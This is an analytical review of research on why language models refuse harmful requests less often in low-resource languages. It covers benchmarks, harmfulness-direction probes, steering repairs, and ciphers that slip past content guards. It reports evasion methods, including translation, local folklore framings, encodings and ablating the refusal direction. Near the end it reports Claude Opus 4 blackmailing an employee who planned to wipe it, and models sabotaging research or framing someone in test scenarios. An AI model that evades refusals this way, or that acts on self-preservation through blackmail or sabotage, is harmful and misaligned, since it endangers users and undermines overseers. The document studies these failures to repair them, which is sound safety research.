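| Medium | 92.5 / 1.6 | 69.8 / 1.1 | 74.4 / 2.5 | 78.9 / 1.7 |
| Low | 70.3 / 10.1 | 32.5 / 5.9 | 28.8 / 13.5 | 43.9 / 9.8 |

On average, the models refused half as many harmful requests in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, and most of the drop occurred in languages below the 0.1% mark. The drop was much steeper for Llama and Qwen than for Gemma, although all three are about the same size, so the amount of web text in a language cannot be the only cause.

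Refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.1% to 9.8%, so the models made more mistakes of both kinds rather than merely becoming more willing to answer. The signal detection measure d′, calculated from the rates in the table, fell from 3.4 to 0.5 for Qwen, from 3.5 to 1.1 for Llama and from 3.7 to 1.8 for Gemma, while the threshold for refusing changed little. Llama refused almost everything written with look-alike letters, but in the low-resource languages all three models answered most harmless requests, and Llama and Qwen answered most harmful ones too.

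The harmless requests came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and did not match the harmful ones by topic. The differences between the two rates are therefore probably larger than they would be on matched requests. But this affects every tier and does not explain the drop between tiers.

Yoruba is an outlier because Qwen refused harmless Yoruba requests almost as often as harmful ones (39.8% and 43.5%). Without Yoruba, the low-resource tier's average refusal rate falls to 6.5% for harmless requests and remains 43.9% for harmful ones.

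Refusal rates also did not always follow the tiers. Llama refused 57.0% of harmful requests in Japanese, a high-resource language, but 76.6% in Hebrew, which has a much smaller share of the web. Gemma refused 86.2% in Swahili and 54.9% in Burmese, although both are in the lowest tier. Aziz and colleagues call web share a coarse measure and say their comparison does not establish that it causes the gap.

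Errors by the judge are unlikely to have created the gap. Human annotators checked 600 replies in the six low-resource languages, and the judge's labels matched theirs on 92.5%. In 32 of the 45 disagreements, the judge labeled the reply a refusal and the annotator did not, so the true refusal rates in these languages may be a few points lower. However, the annotators read the replies in machine translation, which could mislead them in the same way as the judge.

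### Answers from models that barely understand

The more serious doubt is whether the models understood the requests. Aziz and colleagues also gave the models multiple-choice exam questions in four of the low-resource languages, to check that a repair they were testing did no damage. Before the repair, the models scored between 23.0% and 34.5% on these four-option questions, where guessing would score about 25%.

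These scores make some of the low refusal rates hard to interpret. In Amharic, Qwen scored 26.2% on the exam and refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones. Qwen's Amharic may have been so poor that its answers were useless.

A model that does poorly on exams in a language may still understand some of it. Gemma scored only 28.9% in Swahili, yet it refused 86.2% of harmful requests and just 1.0% of harmless ones, which it could not have done by chance. Noticing that a request concerns a bomb takes much less Swahili than answering an exam question about law or physics. Aziz and colleagues also found that the models' internal activations still separated harmful from harmless requests in low-resource languages, and they used this to restore many of the missing refusals. The models therefore seem to have recognised harmful requests more often than they refused them. Refusal rates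 do not measure how much harm the models' answers could have done.

### Requests written in West African languages

A benchmark can avoid bad translations by having speakers write the requests. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) did this for Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. The first three each have tens of millions of native speakers, while Igala has about two million and hardly appears in research on language models. Faruna sent 14 harmful requests in each language, along with English counterparts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model. The model refused about 90% of the requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala.

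Faruna proposes a measure of how much refusal is lost in a language L:

loss(L) = 1 − (refusal rate in L / refusal rate in English)

Faruna's definition of the loss gives 1 − 0.35/0.90 = 0.61 for Igala and 0.39 for Yoruba. He reports 0.55 and 0.35, but these are the differences between the two rates, so they understate the loss.

The requests differed in framing as well as language. The English ones were blunt questions, such as how to kill someone without being caught. The others put a similar aim into a familiar local form, such as a historical drama, a collection of folklore or a scene in which the model plays an adviser to a king. Framings like these can get past refusals in English too. Faruna argues that language matters more than framing, but he gives no separate rates for the same framing in English or for blunt requests in the other languages, so readers cannot tell the two effects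 apart.

The scoring also tends to exaggerate the gap between English and the other languages. A program counted a reply as a refusal if it contained English phrases such as "I can't" and "safety guidelines", or if it was under 20 words long. A longer refusal in Yoruba would therefore count as compliance, a weakness Faruna acknowledges. The sample is also small. A rate of 35% is about five refusals in 14, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16% to 61%, so the order of the four languages could easily be due to chance.

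Four documented answers show harmful compliance, one in each language. In one, Gemini gave instructions in Igala, presented as folklore, for preparing sedative and possibly lethal substances. *LSR* is therefore reasonable evidence that a widely used model from 2025 could fail in these languages, but it is poor evidence of how often the language caused the failures.

### Size and training language in Europe

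*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* introduces RefusEU, a set of harmful requests and replies in 12 European languages. The researchers used it to compare existing models and to retrain two of them. Language models wrote the requests separately in each language rather than translating them, but every language has the same categories of harm and styles of attack, so the sets are comparable. Each language has 1,400 test requests. Two content guards label the replies as safe or unsafe, and GPT-4o mini decides when they disagree.

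The score is the share of unsafe replies, and a confused reply usually counts as safe. Incomprehension can therefore hide a safety failure but is unlikely to create the appearance of one. This makes the results for Llama 3.1 8B stronger evidence of a safety failure than a low refusal rate in Amharic. The model gave unsafe replies to 0.6% of requests in English, 15.4% in Lithuanian, 33.7% in Slovenian and 34.6% in Latvian. On a multiple-choice exam in Lithuanian it scored 42%, well below its 66% in English but far above guessing. The model kept some of its ability but often failed to refuse, which is close to what mismatched generalisation predicts.

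Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model in the same family, had far less of this problem. Its unsafe rate was 3.3% in English, 7.4% in Slovenian and 5.6% in Latvian. In the six languages with the most training text, the smaller and larger models had nearly equal average rates, at 2.0% and 1.6%. In the other six, the averages were 18.5% and 4.4%. The paper calls these six languages low-resource, but they include Polish, which Aziz and colleagues class as high-resource, so "low-resource" here means a much milder shortage of training text.

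For the training experiment, the researchers used versions of both models that other people had already altered to remove most refusals. They taught these versions to refuse again through preference tuning, with 2,889 examples per language and four mixes of languages. The table shows the percentage of unsafe replies in the six higher-resource languages and in the other six.

| Version | 8B, higher-resource | 8B, other six | 70B, higher-resource | 70B, other six |
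|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals removed | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| Retrained in English only | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Retrained in the six higher-resource languages | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| Retrained in all except English | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| Retrained in all 12 languages | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Refusals learned in English largely carried over to other languages. Training on English examples alone cut the larger model's unsafe rate in the six lower-resource languages from 68.7% to 9.1%. This is a strong objection to any version of the coverage argument that attributes refusals outside the training examples to luck. But the transfer was incomplete. After the same training, the larger model responded unsafely to 0.05% of requests in English and 19.8% in Slovenian.

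Training in all 12 languages was clearly the best of the four mixes for the 70B model but on average the worst for the 8B model, although the paper's text describes it as the best for both. The mixes ranged from 2,889 examples in English to 34,668 in all 12 languages, so the larger model may have gained from more examples as well as from their variety. The mix without English was nearly as large as the full one, at 31,779 examples, but left more unsafe replies in both groups of languages, which suggests that the number of examples doesn't fully explain the gain.

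The smaller model may have done well after training in English because it often stopped replying in the user's language. The share of its replies in the right language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. If it was switching to English, it may have been safer because it was replying in the language of its safety examples. The 70B model almost always replied in the language of the question and was less safe after the same training. Even if switching languages made the smaller model safer, it would be a drawback for users who want replies in their own language.

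The researchers also trained a copy of the 8B model on each language alone, using the same number of examples for each. The copy trained in English gave 6.2% unsafe replies in Latvian, fewer than the 8.1% from the copy trained in Latvian itself. The Latvian copy also gave 35.0% unsafe replies in English. Related languages helped each other. Polish and Czech showed similar results from the same training, as did Spanish and Portuguese. Adding examples in the language where a small model fails is therefore not always the best fix, because the model may learn more from examples in a language it is proficient in.

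Two features of the design limit these conclusions. The models had received ordinary safety training before other people removed their refusals, so the new examples may have restored old behaviour, which could be easier than teaching it from scratch. The test set also has no harmless requests. Because every preferred reply in the training data was a refusal, the models may have learned to refuse harmless questions about drugs or elections, and exam scores, which barely changed after training, would not show this.

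### What the largest developers test

Results for the strongest models look very different. In the standard test reported in Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the share of harmful requests that received harmless responses ranged from 99.11% to 99.87% across seven languages, and was lowest in English.

| Language | Harmful requests answered harmlessly | Harmless requests refused |
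|---|---|---|
| English | 99.11% | 0.37% |
| Russian | 99.61% | 0.35% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 99.64% | 0.56% |
| French | 99.72% | 0.54% |
| Korean | 99.72% | 0.82% |
| Hindi | 99.78% | 1.06% |
| Arabic | 99.87% | 1.09% |

Opus 4.6 probably did so well in Arabic and Hindi because it was more cautious in those languages, without being better at recognising harm. It refused about three times as many harmless requests in them as in English, as the second column of figures shows. The differences are small. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier and less capable model, showed the more familiar pattern, with 98.60% in English and lower rates in all six other languages, down to 97.09% in Korean.

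These results don't cover low-resource languages. All seven languages have very many speakers and a large presence on the web. In the tiers used by Aziz and colleagues, four are high-resource and three are medium-resource. Even the small open models in that study performed fairly well in those two tiers. A model could have a severe problem in a low-resource language such as Khmer and still produce exactly the results in this table.

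Newer cards give less detail about language. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, in the same seven languages but gives only a combined rate of 96.34% when developers use the model without added instructions. In September, it reported 94.67% for Claude Mythos 5.1. If each language had the same number of requests, that could mean the model failed on about 5% of requests in every language, or on 37% in one language and none in the others. The second is unlikely, because Anthropic traces most of the shortfall relative to Opus 5 to requests about illegal substances. With Anthropic's standard instructions for its chat service, the rate rose to 99.53%. Anthropic also measured Opus 5's general knowledge in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, so it has the means to test the model in many more languages than the seven it uses for refusals.

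Outside researchers have filled part of this gap. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) runs MultiJail, the test that Deng and colleagues introduced, on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026. Native speakers translated MultiJail's 315 harmful English requests into nine other languages, which avoids the worst problems of machine translation. The researchers compared the rate of unsafe replies in three low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) with the rate in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. For every leading model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the two rates were within one percentage point. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were slightly safer in the low-resource languages, by 0.2 and 0.3 points.

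This is the best evidence that the 2023 gap has largely closed in leading models, at least for plain requests in these three languages. But each of these languages has many times more speakers than Igala. MultiJail has also been public for years, so developers may have trained their models on it or on similar requests. And it contains no harmless requests, so the low unsafe rates could partly come from needless refusals.

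*AfriGuard* (2026), a benchmark of African languages, is less encouraging. It finds that strong models keep much of their English safety performance in these languages, while smaller models lose more. Even so, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5 had the best average F1 scores, at only 54%, and nearly all models did better on the same prompts in English. F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms, so a score of 54% does not mean that a model complied with 46% of harmful requests, and it cannot be compared directly with the MultiJail results.

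It is unclear why the leading models improved. If Millidge is right, a model should refuse more unsafe requests in a language as it learns that language better, even without new safety data. Developers may equally have added safety examples in Swahili and Bengali, which would support Wei and colleagues' view that safety training has to broaden along with ability. The two Llama models weakly support Millidge's argument. They come from the same developer and generation, and presumably had similar safety data, yet the larger one gave unsafe replies in Latvian about one-sixth as often. But the 70B model retrained only in English still failed on a fifth of the Slovenian requests, although its command of Slovenian had not changed.

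## Measurements inside models and content guards

When a model answers a harmful request in Khmer, it may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised the harm and failed to act on it. Refusal rates cannot distinguish these failures, because the reply looks the same either way. To fix the first, developers have to teach the model to recognise harm in Khmer, whereas to fix the second they only need to connect its existing recognition to refusing.

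The difference also matters for the dispute between Millidge, who was writing mostly about judgement, and Soares, who was writing about behaviour. A model that recognises a harmful request in Khmer and answers it anyway would support both views.

A third possibility is that the model did not understand the request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examines this in four models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. The models identified the goal of 99.2% of English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% of requests in four lower-resource languages. Their rate of harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in those languages, but the drop came from requests they had not understood. When they had understood the request, the rate was about as high as in English (71.0% against 67.9%). These models also gave harmful answers to most English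 requests, so they had little safe behaviour to lose. Models that reliably refuse harmful requests in English but not in other languages are a better test of recognition.

### Activations and the harmfulness direction

A language model processes text in a series of layers, often several dozen. At each layer, it holds a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token, and the next layer adds to their values. The list at the last token of a request reflects what the model has computed so far about the whole request.

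A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers choose the weights using requests they have already labelled. If the probe then sorts new requests correctly, the activations must contain something that distinguishes the two kinds of request, though the model may not use it.

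The harmfulness direction gives one of the simplest probes. Aziz and colleagues averaged the activations at the last token over many harmful requests, giving μ_H, and over many harmless ones, giving μ_N. The direction v is the difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, and the score s(x) measures how far the activation h(x) of a request x lies along it:

v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

s(x) = h(x) · v

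Suppose a model had only two activations, with averages of (4, 5) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). A new request with activations (3, 4) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.0. The harmful average scores 6.4 and the harmless average 1.4, so the new request looks more like the harmful ones. Many papers call v the refusal direction, because removing it from the activations tends to stop a model from refusing.

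### Lower scores in the same order

In an influential earlier paper, *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless requests into 13 languages and measured how cleanly the two groups of activations separated. They used the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when each point lies much closer to its own group than to the other. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 in English but 0.22 in German and 0.23 in Chinese. They concluded that weak recognition of harmful requests, measured by this poor separation, was a key reason for failures outside English.

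Some of their own figures fit this explanation poorly. The same model scored 0.32 in Yoruba, better than in German, yet it complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German, so the score is a poor guide to where this model fails. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact cluster, which raises the score even though the separation is poor.

Aziz and colleagues used an extended version of the same requests. They computed the direction from ten high-resource languages pooled together, then used it to score requests in the other 13 without refitting it. They measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was above 0.85 for most languages and far above 0.5 for even the weakest, including languages in which the models answered most harmful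 requests. They conclude that a complete lack of information about harm cannot explain many of the failures.

But harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages in all three models. This could matter even though the order of the scores has hardly changed. In an invented example, a model refuses any request scoring above 4. In English, four harmful requests score 5, 6, 7 and 8, and four harmless ones score 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the model makes no mistakes. In Khmer, every score is 2.5 lower. The harmful requests now score 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5, and the model refuses only two of them. The AUC is still 1, because every harmful request outscores every harmless one, and a threshold of 1.5 would separate them perfectly.

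Real models have no such explicit threshold, and the example shows that recognition is a matter of degree. A harmful Khmer request with a score of 2.5 stands out from harmless Khmer requests, but an English request with the same score would look harmless. One could describe this as either a failure to act on a signal or a signal that is too weak. The paper's title, *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, distinguishes between these more sharply than the measurements do.

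### Harm or phrasing

A high AUC is evidence that the model recognizes harm only if the direction tracks harm, and it may track something easier to detect. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish datasets of harmful requests from everyday instructions. The probes were at least 98% accurate on new requests from the same datasets. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of these requests as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased the requests, accuracy rose to 83% to 100% in the cases tested. The probes had apparently learned how people phrase benchmark questions. A method that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well on the original task.

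This criticism also applies to the multilingual results, because the harmful requests there come partly from two of the same collections (AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct) and the harmless ones from the same everyday instructions (Alpaca). Some of the separation in Khmer may reflect the style of the requests. However, a probe that can separate requests by style alone doesn't need to learn anything else, so its mistakes about bread don't show that the model lacks a concept of harm.

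Matched pairs of requests remove much of the doubt. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) paired each of 100 harmful requests with a harmless counterpart and translated both into five Indian languages. They tested Sarvam-30B, an open model designed for those languages and English that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They computed a separate harmfulness direction for each language and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In the middle of the network, the English direction had a similarity of about 0.90 with the Indian ones, which had a similarity of about 0.95 with each other. Before scaling to length 1, the English difference vector had a length of 37.4, and the Indian ones had lengths between 22 and 25. The model thus represented harm in nearly the same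 direction in each language but less strongly outside English, much as in the Khmer example.

### Changing the activations

All of these measurements are correlations, so the score could rise with harm without affecting the reply. To test for an effect, researchers change the activations while the model is running and see whether its behaviour changes.

Two changes are common. Removing the direction replaces h with h − (h · v)v, which sets the score to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. Adding the direction replaces h with h + λv, which raises the score by λ. Aziz and colleagues tried removal at each layer in turn, using requests in high-resource languages. At the most effective layer, Qwen2.5 7B went from refusing most harmful requests to refusing almost none, and the refusal rates of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B fell below 15%. Adding the direction in low-resource languages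 restored many refusals, but reaching the peak refusal rate took a larger λ than in high-resource languages. We would expect this given the downward shift, so the two findings together are better evidence that the shift is linked to the missing refusals than either is alone.

Any large change to a model's internal state might alter its answer, so such experiments also need a control. Kompella and Mahajan took requests in the Indian languages that Sarvam had previously answered and added the harmfulness direction at every step as it wrote new replies. The model then refused 65% of the harmful requests (95% interval 50% to 78%) and 4% of the harmless ones. A random direction of the same size made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests. The effect therefore depends much more on the direction of the change than on its size.

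They also found that recognising harm and producing a refusal involve different parts of the computation. When they added the harmfulness direction only once, before the model began to write, its effect faded within about two layers and never reached the output. The change in activations that accompanied a refusal came late in the network and was almost perpendicular to that direction. Sarvam is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its 128 specialised components, or experts, at each layer. In the middle layers, five to seven of the ten experts most closely associated with harm were the same in English as in each Indian language, but at the last layer at most two were. A shared signal could therefore feed into separate components for each language, some of them less reliable, though the evidence for this is again a correlation. The steering results also come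 from a single model, which reasons mostly in English script even when the question is in Tamil.

### A repair with 32 examples

Adding the direction to every request would make a model refuse harmless ones too. In the invented Khmer example, adding 5 to every score would catch all four harmful requests but also move two harmless ones over the threshold. Aziz and colleagues therefore built a gate that selects which requests to add the direction to.

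The gate first measures a request along ten directions that summarise the harmfulness directions of the ten high-resource languages, and a small classifier combines the measurements into one score. The gate then compares the score with a threshold, which the researchers adjusted using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the low-resource language. Without changing the model's weights, it adds the pooled direction to the activations if the score is above the threshold and removes it otherwise.

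Aziz and colleagues measured the result as selectivity, their name for the harm gap in percentage points. The table gives averages over three models and six low-resource languages. CAST and AdaSteer are existing methods that also adjust activations during a reply, adapted here to use the same examples.

| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
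| No change | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 |
| Gate with 32 examples of each kind | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |
| CAST | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |

CAST did no better than leaving the models unchanged, and AdaSteer did much worse because it made them refuse half of the harmless requests. The unchanged models are the more informative baseline for the gate, which improved selectivity over them by about 20 points. With the gate, accuracy on multiple-choice exams hardly changed, and replies took only 1% to 2% longer.

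Two of the models achieved most of their gain without examples in the new language. A gate calibrated only on high-resource languages raised selectivity from 15.3 to 38.6 for Qwen and from 60.1 to 75.6 for Gemma, and the 64 extra examples added about four points to each. For Llama, the same gate lowered selectivity from 26.6 to 19.0, and the extra examples then raised it to 41.5. Llama's scores evidently shift in ways that cannot be predicted from high-resource languages.

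After the full repair, Gemma still failed to refuse 9% of harmful requests, Qwen 37% and Llama 52%. Nearly all of Gemma's remaining failures were requests that the gate had classed as harmless. Two-thirds of Qwen's were requests that the gate had correctly classed as harmful, but the push did not produce a refusal. Llama's failures were split about evenly between the two kinds. Qwen did worst in Amharic, where the gate recognised 84% of the harmful requests but the model still failed to refuse 68%. Some of these replies may have been harmless nonsense, because Qwen's Amharic is very poor and the judge was told to count garbled text as a failure to refuse.

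The gate also detected harmful requests from outside the translated benchmark. On IndoSafety requests in five varieties of Indonesian and related languages, it missed only about 5% of the harmful ones. The models refused 60–89% of these harmful requests with the gate, compared with 6–16% without it. Native speakers had written or edited the requests, so clumsy translation is unlikely to explain the result. But the harmless requests used to test the gate still came from Alpaca, so it may have told the two sets apart partly by style.

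The results favour Millidge on recognition, at least for these small models. The models recognise harm well beyond the languages in which they reliably refuse, and a few dozen examples can sometimes connect recognition to refusal. The results also support his critics, because the models did not make that connection without the examples.

### The dispute over a shared direction

Other researchers have looked for the same signal in African languages and found almost nothing. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, translated a set of harmful requests into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and native speakers corrected the translations and wrote a more local version of each. The researchers then measured how much of the English difference between harmful and harmless requests remained in each language:

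retained = (r_en · r_L) / (r_en · r_en) × 100%

Here r_en is the unscaled difference between the harmful and harmless averages in English, and r_L is the same difference in language L. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, less than 10% remained, and in several the figure was negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama 3.1 8B, at 27%. Oppong and colleagues take this as strong evidence against a universal representation of harm.

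The choice of models and languages cannot explain the conflict with Aziz and colleagues, because both teams tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B and included Amharic and Swahili. But the teams used different measures. An AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while the retained share depends on the gap between the average scores for harmful and harmless requests. If that gap were 5 points in English and 0.4 in Hausa along the same direction, only 8% would remain, but every harmful request could still outscore every harmless one if scores varied little within each group.

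That explains small positive shares but not negative ones. For Amharic in Llama the share was −7.4%, so the harmful requests scored lower on average than the harmless ones. This is hard to reconcile with an AUC far above 0.5 for the same language and model, so the two teams must have measured different things.

The most likely cause is the choice of harmless requests. Aziz and colleagues used the same everyday instructions in every language. Oppong and colleagues took theirs from a prompt-safety dataset for English, a collection of parallel sentences for Twi and collections of instructions for the other three languages. The difference between the harmful and harmless averages in each language therefore also reflects whatever else distinguishes those collections, such as their topics or whether they consist of questions or statements. Those extra differences could easily point in unrelated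 directions and outweigh the effect of harm. The same problem affects Oppong and colleagues' finding that the literal and local versions of the harmful requests had nearly identical directions (similarities of 0.95 to 0.996). Both directions were calculated by subtracting the same harmless average, which makes them more similar whatever the requests say.

The choice of layer may also matter. Oppong and colleagues measured every model at layer 16, whereas Aziz and colleagues chose the layer where removal had the greatest effect, which was 10 for Llama and 15 for Qwen. This difference might explain some of the conflict over Llama, but hardly any of the conflict over Qwen, because layers 15 and 16 are adjacent. Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and recommend interventions as the next step. Repeating their measurements with the same harmless requests in every language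 would take less work and might settle most of the dispute.

A third study, *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, did intervene, removing the refusal direction from Qwen2.5 14B and testing the model in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. It repeats an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who found that removing the direction learned from English, German, Chinese or Thai made models comply with most harmful requests in every language they tested. Yoruba was their only clearly low-resource language. The unmodified Qwen model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

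Adding the direction learned from English lowered compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. It therefore worked in languages where the model hardly ever refused, though it restored only about half of the refusals. The direction learned from Bashkir transferred less well to English, where removing it left compliance almost unchanged, at 5.9%.

The paper reports that removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 4.9% to 33.2% in English and from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian, so the direction must have captured part of what drives refusal in those languages. The paper's conclusion that directions from Bashkir and Tajik fail to affect refusals reliably in any language understates this effect. The Bashkir direction was perpendicular to the English one at the layer chosen for English, but resembled it more closely at later layers. A comparison at one fixed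 layer, like that of Oppong and colleagues, would miss such a similarity.

These findings are compatible with those of Aziz and colleagues. A direction learned from a language in which the model reliably refuses also works, though less strongly, in languages where it does not, while a direction learned from a neglected language is noisy. Both "universal" and "illusion" are too strong for this pattern. Aziz and colleagues likewise found that, with only a few examples in a low-resource language, adjusting the threshold on the high-resource direction usually worked better than computing a new direction from those examples.

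### What content guards read

When a content guard, a model that screens requests, passes a harmful request written in a cipher, it may have been unable to read the request, or it may have read it and passed it anyway. More training on verdicts will not help in the first case but might in the second. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, examined two open guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, using 19 encodings of 100 harmful requests and 100 matched harmless ones.

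The researchers trained a linear probe on the guard's activations for plain-text requests and applied it, without retraining, to the encoded versions. If the probe could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones, the guard had presumably recovered some of the content. In the same pass, they recorded whether the guard labelled the request unsafe.

A standard test of the probe overstated what Llama Guard could read. The test compares the probe's performance with its performance on randomly shuffled labels, and the probe passed on 17 of the 19 encodings for Llama Guard and 12 for WildGuard. In one cipher, which shifts every letter along the alphabet, the probe suggested that Llama Guard could read 77 of the 100 harmful requests, though the guard blocked none. This result was false, because the language model from which Meta built Llama Guard could not decode any of the requests in that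 cipher.

The probe relied partly on the length of the request. The harmful requests are slightly longer on average than the harmless ones, and a longer request stays longer in any of these ciphers. Length alone gives an AUC of 0.65 without any decoding. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling labels only among requests of similar length, so that a probe relying on length would do equally well on the shuffled labels. They then added two more checks. The table shows how many of the 19 encodings passed each successive check.

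| Check | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Better than shuffled labels | 17 | 12 |
| Better than labels shuffled within similar lengths | 6 | 7 |
| Clearly better than on encodings that the underlying model cannot decode | 4 | 4 |
| Still better on requests the probe has not seen in plain text | 3 | 4 |

Encodings that the underlying model cannot decode provide a baseline for the probe. The guard presumably cannot decode them either, so whatever the probe picks up there must come from surface features. Only this comparison exposed the false result for the letter-shifting cipher, which had passed the correction for length. The last check tests for memorisation, because a probe trained on a request in plain text may recognise that same request in encoded form without detecting harm. Training on half of the requests and testing on the other half lowered the best AUC from 0.985 to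 0.845.

The blocking rates needed controls, including harmless requests and plain text in the same wrapper. These showed that WildGuard's blocks revealed little about how it judged requests encoded with combining marks, which attach accents to letters. It had seemed to read many of the harmful requests in this encoding and let most of them through, but it blocked only 25 of 100 of them, compared with 44 of 100 harmless plain-text requests in the same wrapper. Removing this encoding left three encodings for each guard, one of which only reversed the order of the words and was still readable.

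Among the other two, the clearest result was for text with invisible characters between the letters. Llama Guard blocked 83 of the 100 harmful requests in this form and WildGuard blocked 71. By the strictest count, Llama Guard recovered the content of about eight more requests but still passed them, and WildGuard did the same with about seven. Zhang and colleagues regard these as minimum figures, because a probe trained on half the requests misses some content. For look-alike letters, the counts were about three and four, and could have been zero.

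Neither guard blocked more than two of 100 harmful requests in any cipher, and the probe could not establish whether either guard had decoded the requests. Zhang and colleagues label these cases "unmeasured" rather than "not decoded", because a guard might represent the content in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. The guards probably did fail to decode many of them, since one guard's underlying model could not decode 12 of the 19 encodings at all, and the other's could not decode 14.

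The researchers also did not intervene on the activations, so even the seven or eight cases show only that the content was present in them. That content may not have been available to the computation that produces the guard's verdict. Removing the probe's direction and checking whether the verdict changes would test this, as removing the harmfulness direction did for chat models. If the verdict stayed the same, training on more labelled examples would first have to connect the content to the verdict.

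## Training experiments: from chat to tool use

Researchers can test whether training data causes a model to misbehave by changing the data. They train copies of the same model on data that differs in only one set of examples, then test every copy in a setting that none of the examples covered. If the copies behave differently by more than chance would explain, the examples must be the cause. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between languages or encodings, where outsiders have to guess what the developer's safety data contained.

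The test problems have to differ in kind from the training examples, because a model can learn the right response to a familiar kind of problem and nothing broader. Even if adding data improves the model's behavior on such a test, that does not necessarily mean a lack of that data caused the original failure.

### Blackmail in an invented company

The most detailed case comes from 2025, when Anthropic tested models in fictional agentic dilemmas. In one, the model handles a company's e-mail and has the goal of serving American interests. It reads that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96% of runs. The model's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools, so this setting was unusual for it. The prompt was otherwise ordinary, with no encoded or badly translated text.

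Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations:

1. Anthropic's safety training was accidentally rewarding this behaviour.
2. Training for other purposes, such as coding, had generalised badly.
3. Safety training had left a gap, in which the model fell back on its pretraining prior.

They now think the gap was largely responsible. In their view, the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way such stories usually go. Its training data includes a great deal of science fiction, in which AI often behaves badly.

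In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 had an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved significantly more often when the prompt gave the AI a randomly chosen name than when it called the AI Claude, although the rate was still high for Claude. Safety training had apparently taught the model how Claude behaves, so the training had less effect when the model was given another name. This looks like a mild, naturally occurring case of a conditional policy.

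The researchers also tried to change the prior directly. They trained a pretrained model on 14 million tokens of fiction in which an AI behaves well, then gave it brief general chat training. A comparison model received the same chat training without the fiction. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less, and the stories must have caused the difference, although none was specifically about blackmail or the other test situations.

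To check whether safety training was itself rewarding blackmail, researchers ran reinforcement learning on a smaller model, using some of Anthropic's harmlessness environments. Misconduct fell during the run even without any new documents, which counts against that explanation. The run is much weaker evidence about coding and other training, because it included only harmlessness environments. Models with only pretraining and light fine-tuning already chose blackmail more than 60% of the time, which is better evidence that this other training was not the cause. But the fine-tuning used transcripts from one of Anthropic's production training runs, and these could have passed on habits that a model had acquired there.

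### Demonstrations and reasons

Anthropic calls these tests honeypots because each offers the model a tempting chance to misbehave. Kutasov and colleagues averaged the results of three, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They used models whose pretraining had ended before Anthropic published the scenarios, so the pretraining data could not have included them. The table shows the results of fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on different data.

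| Added training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with fuller ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

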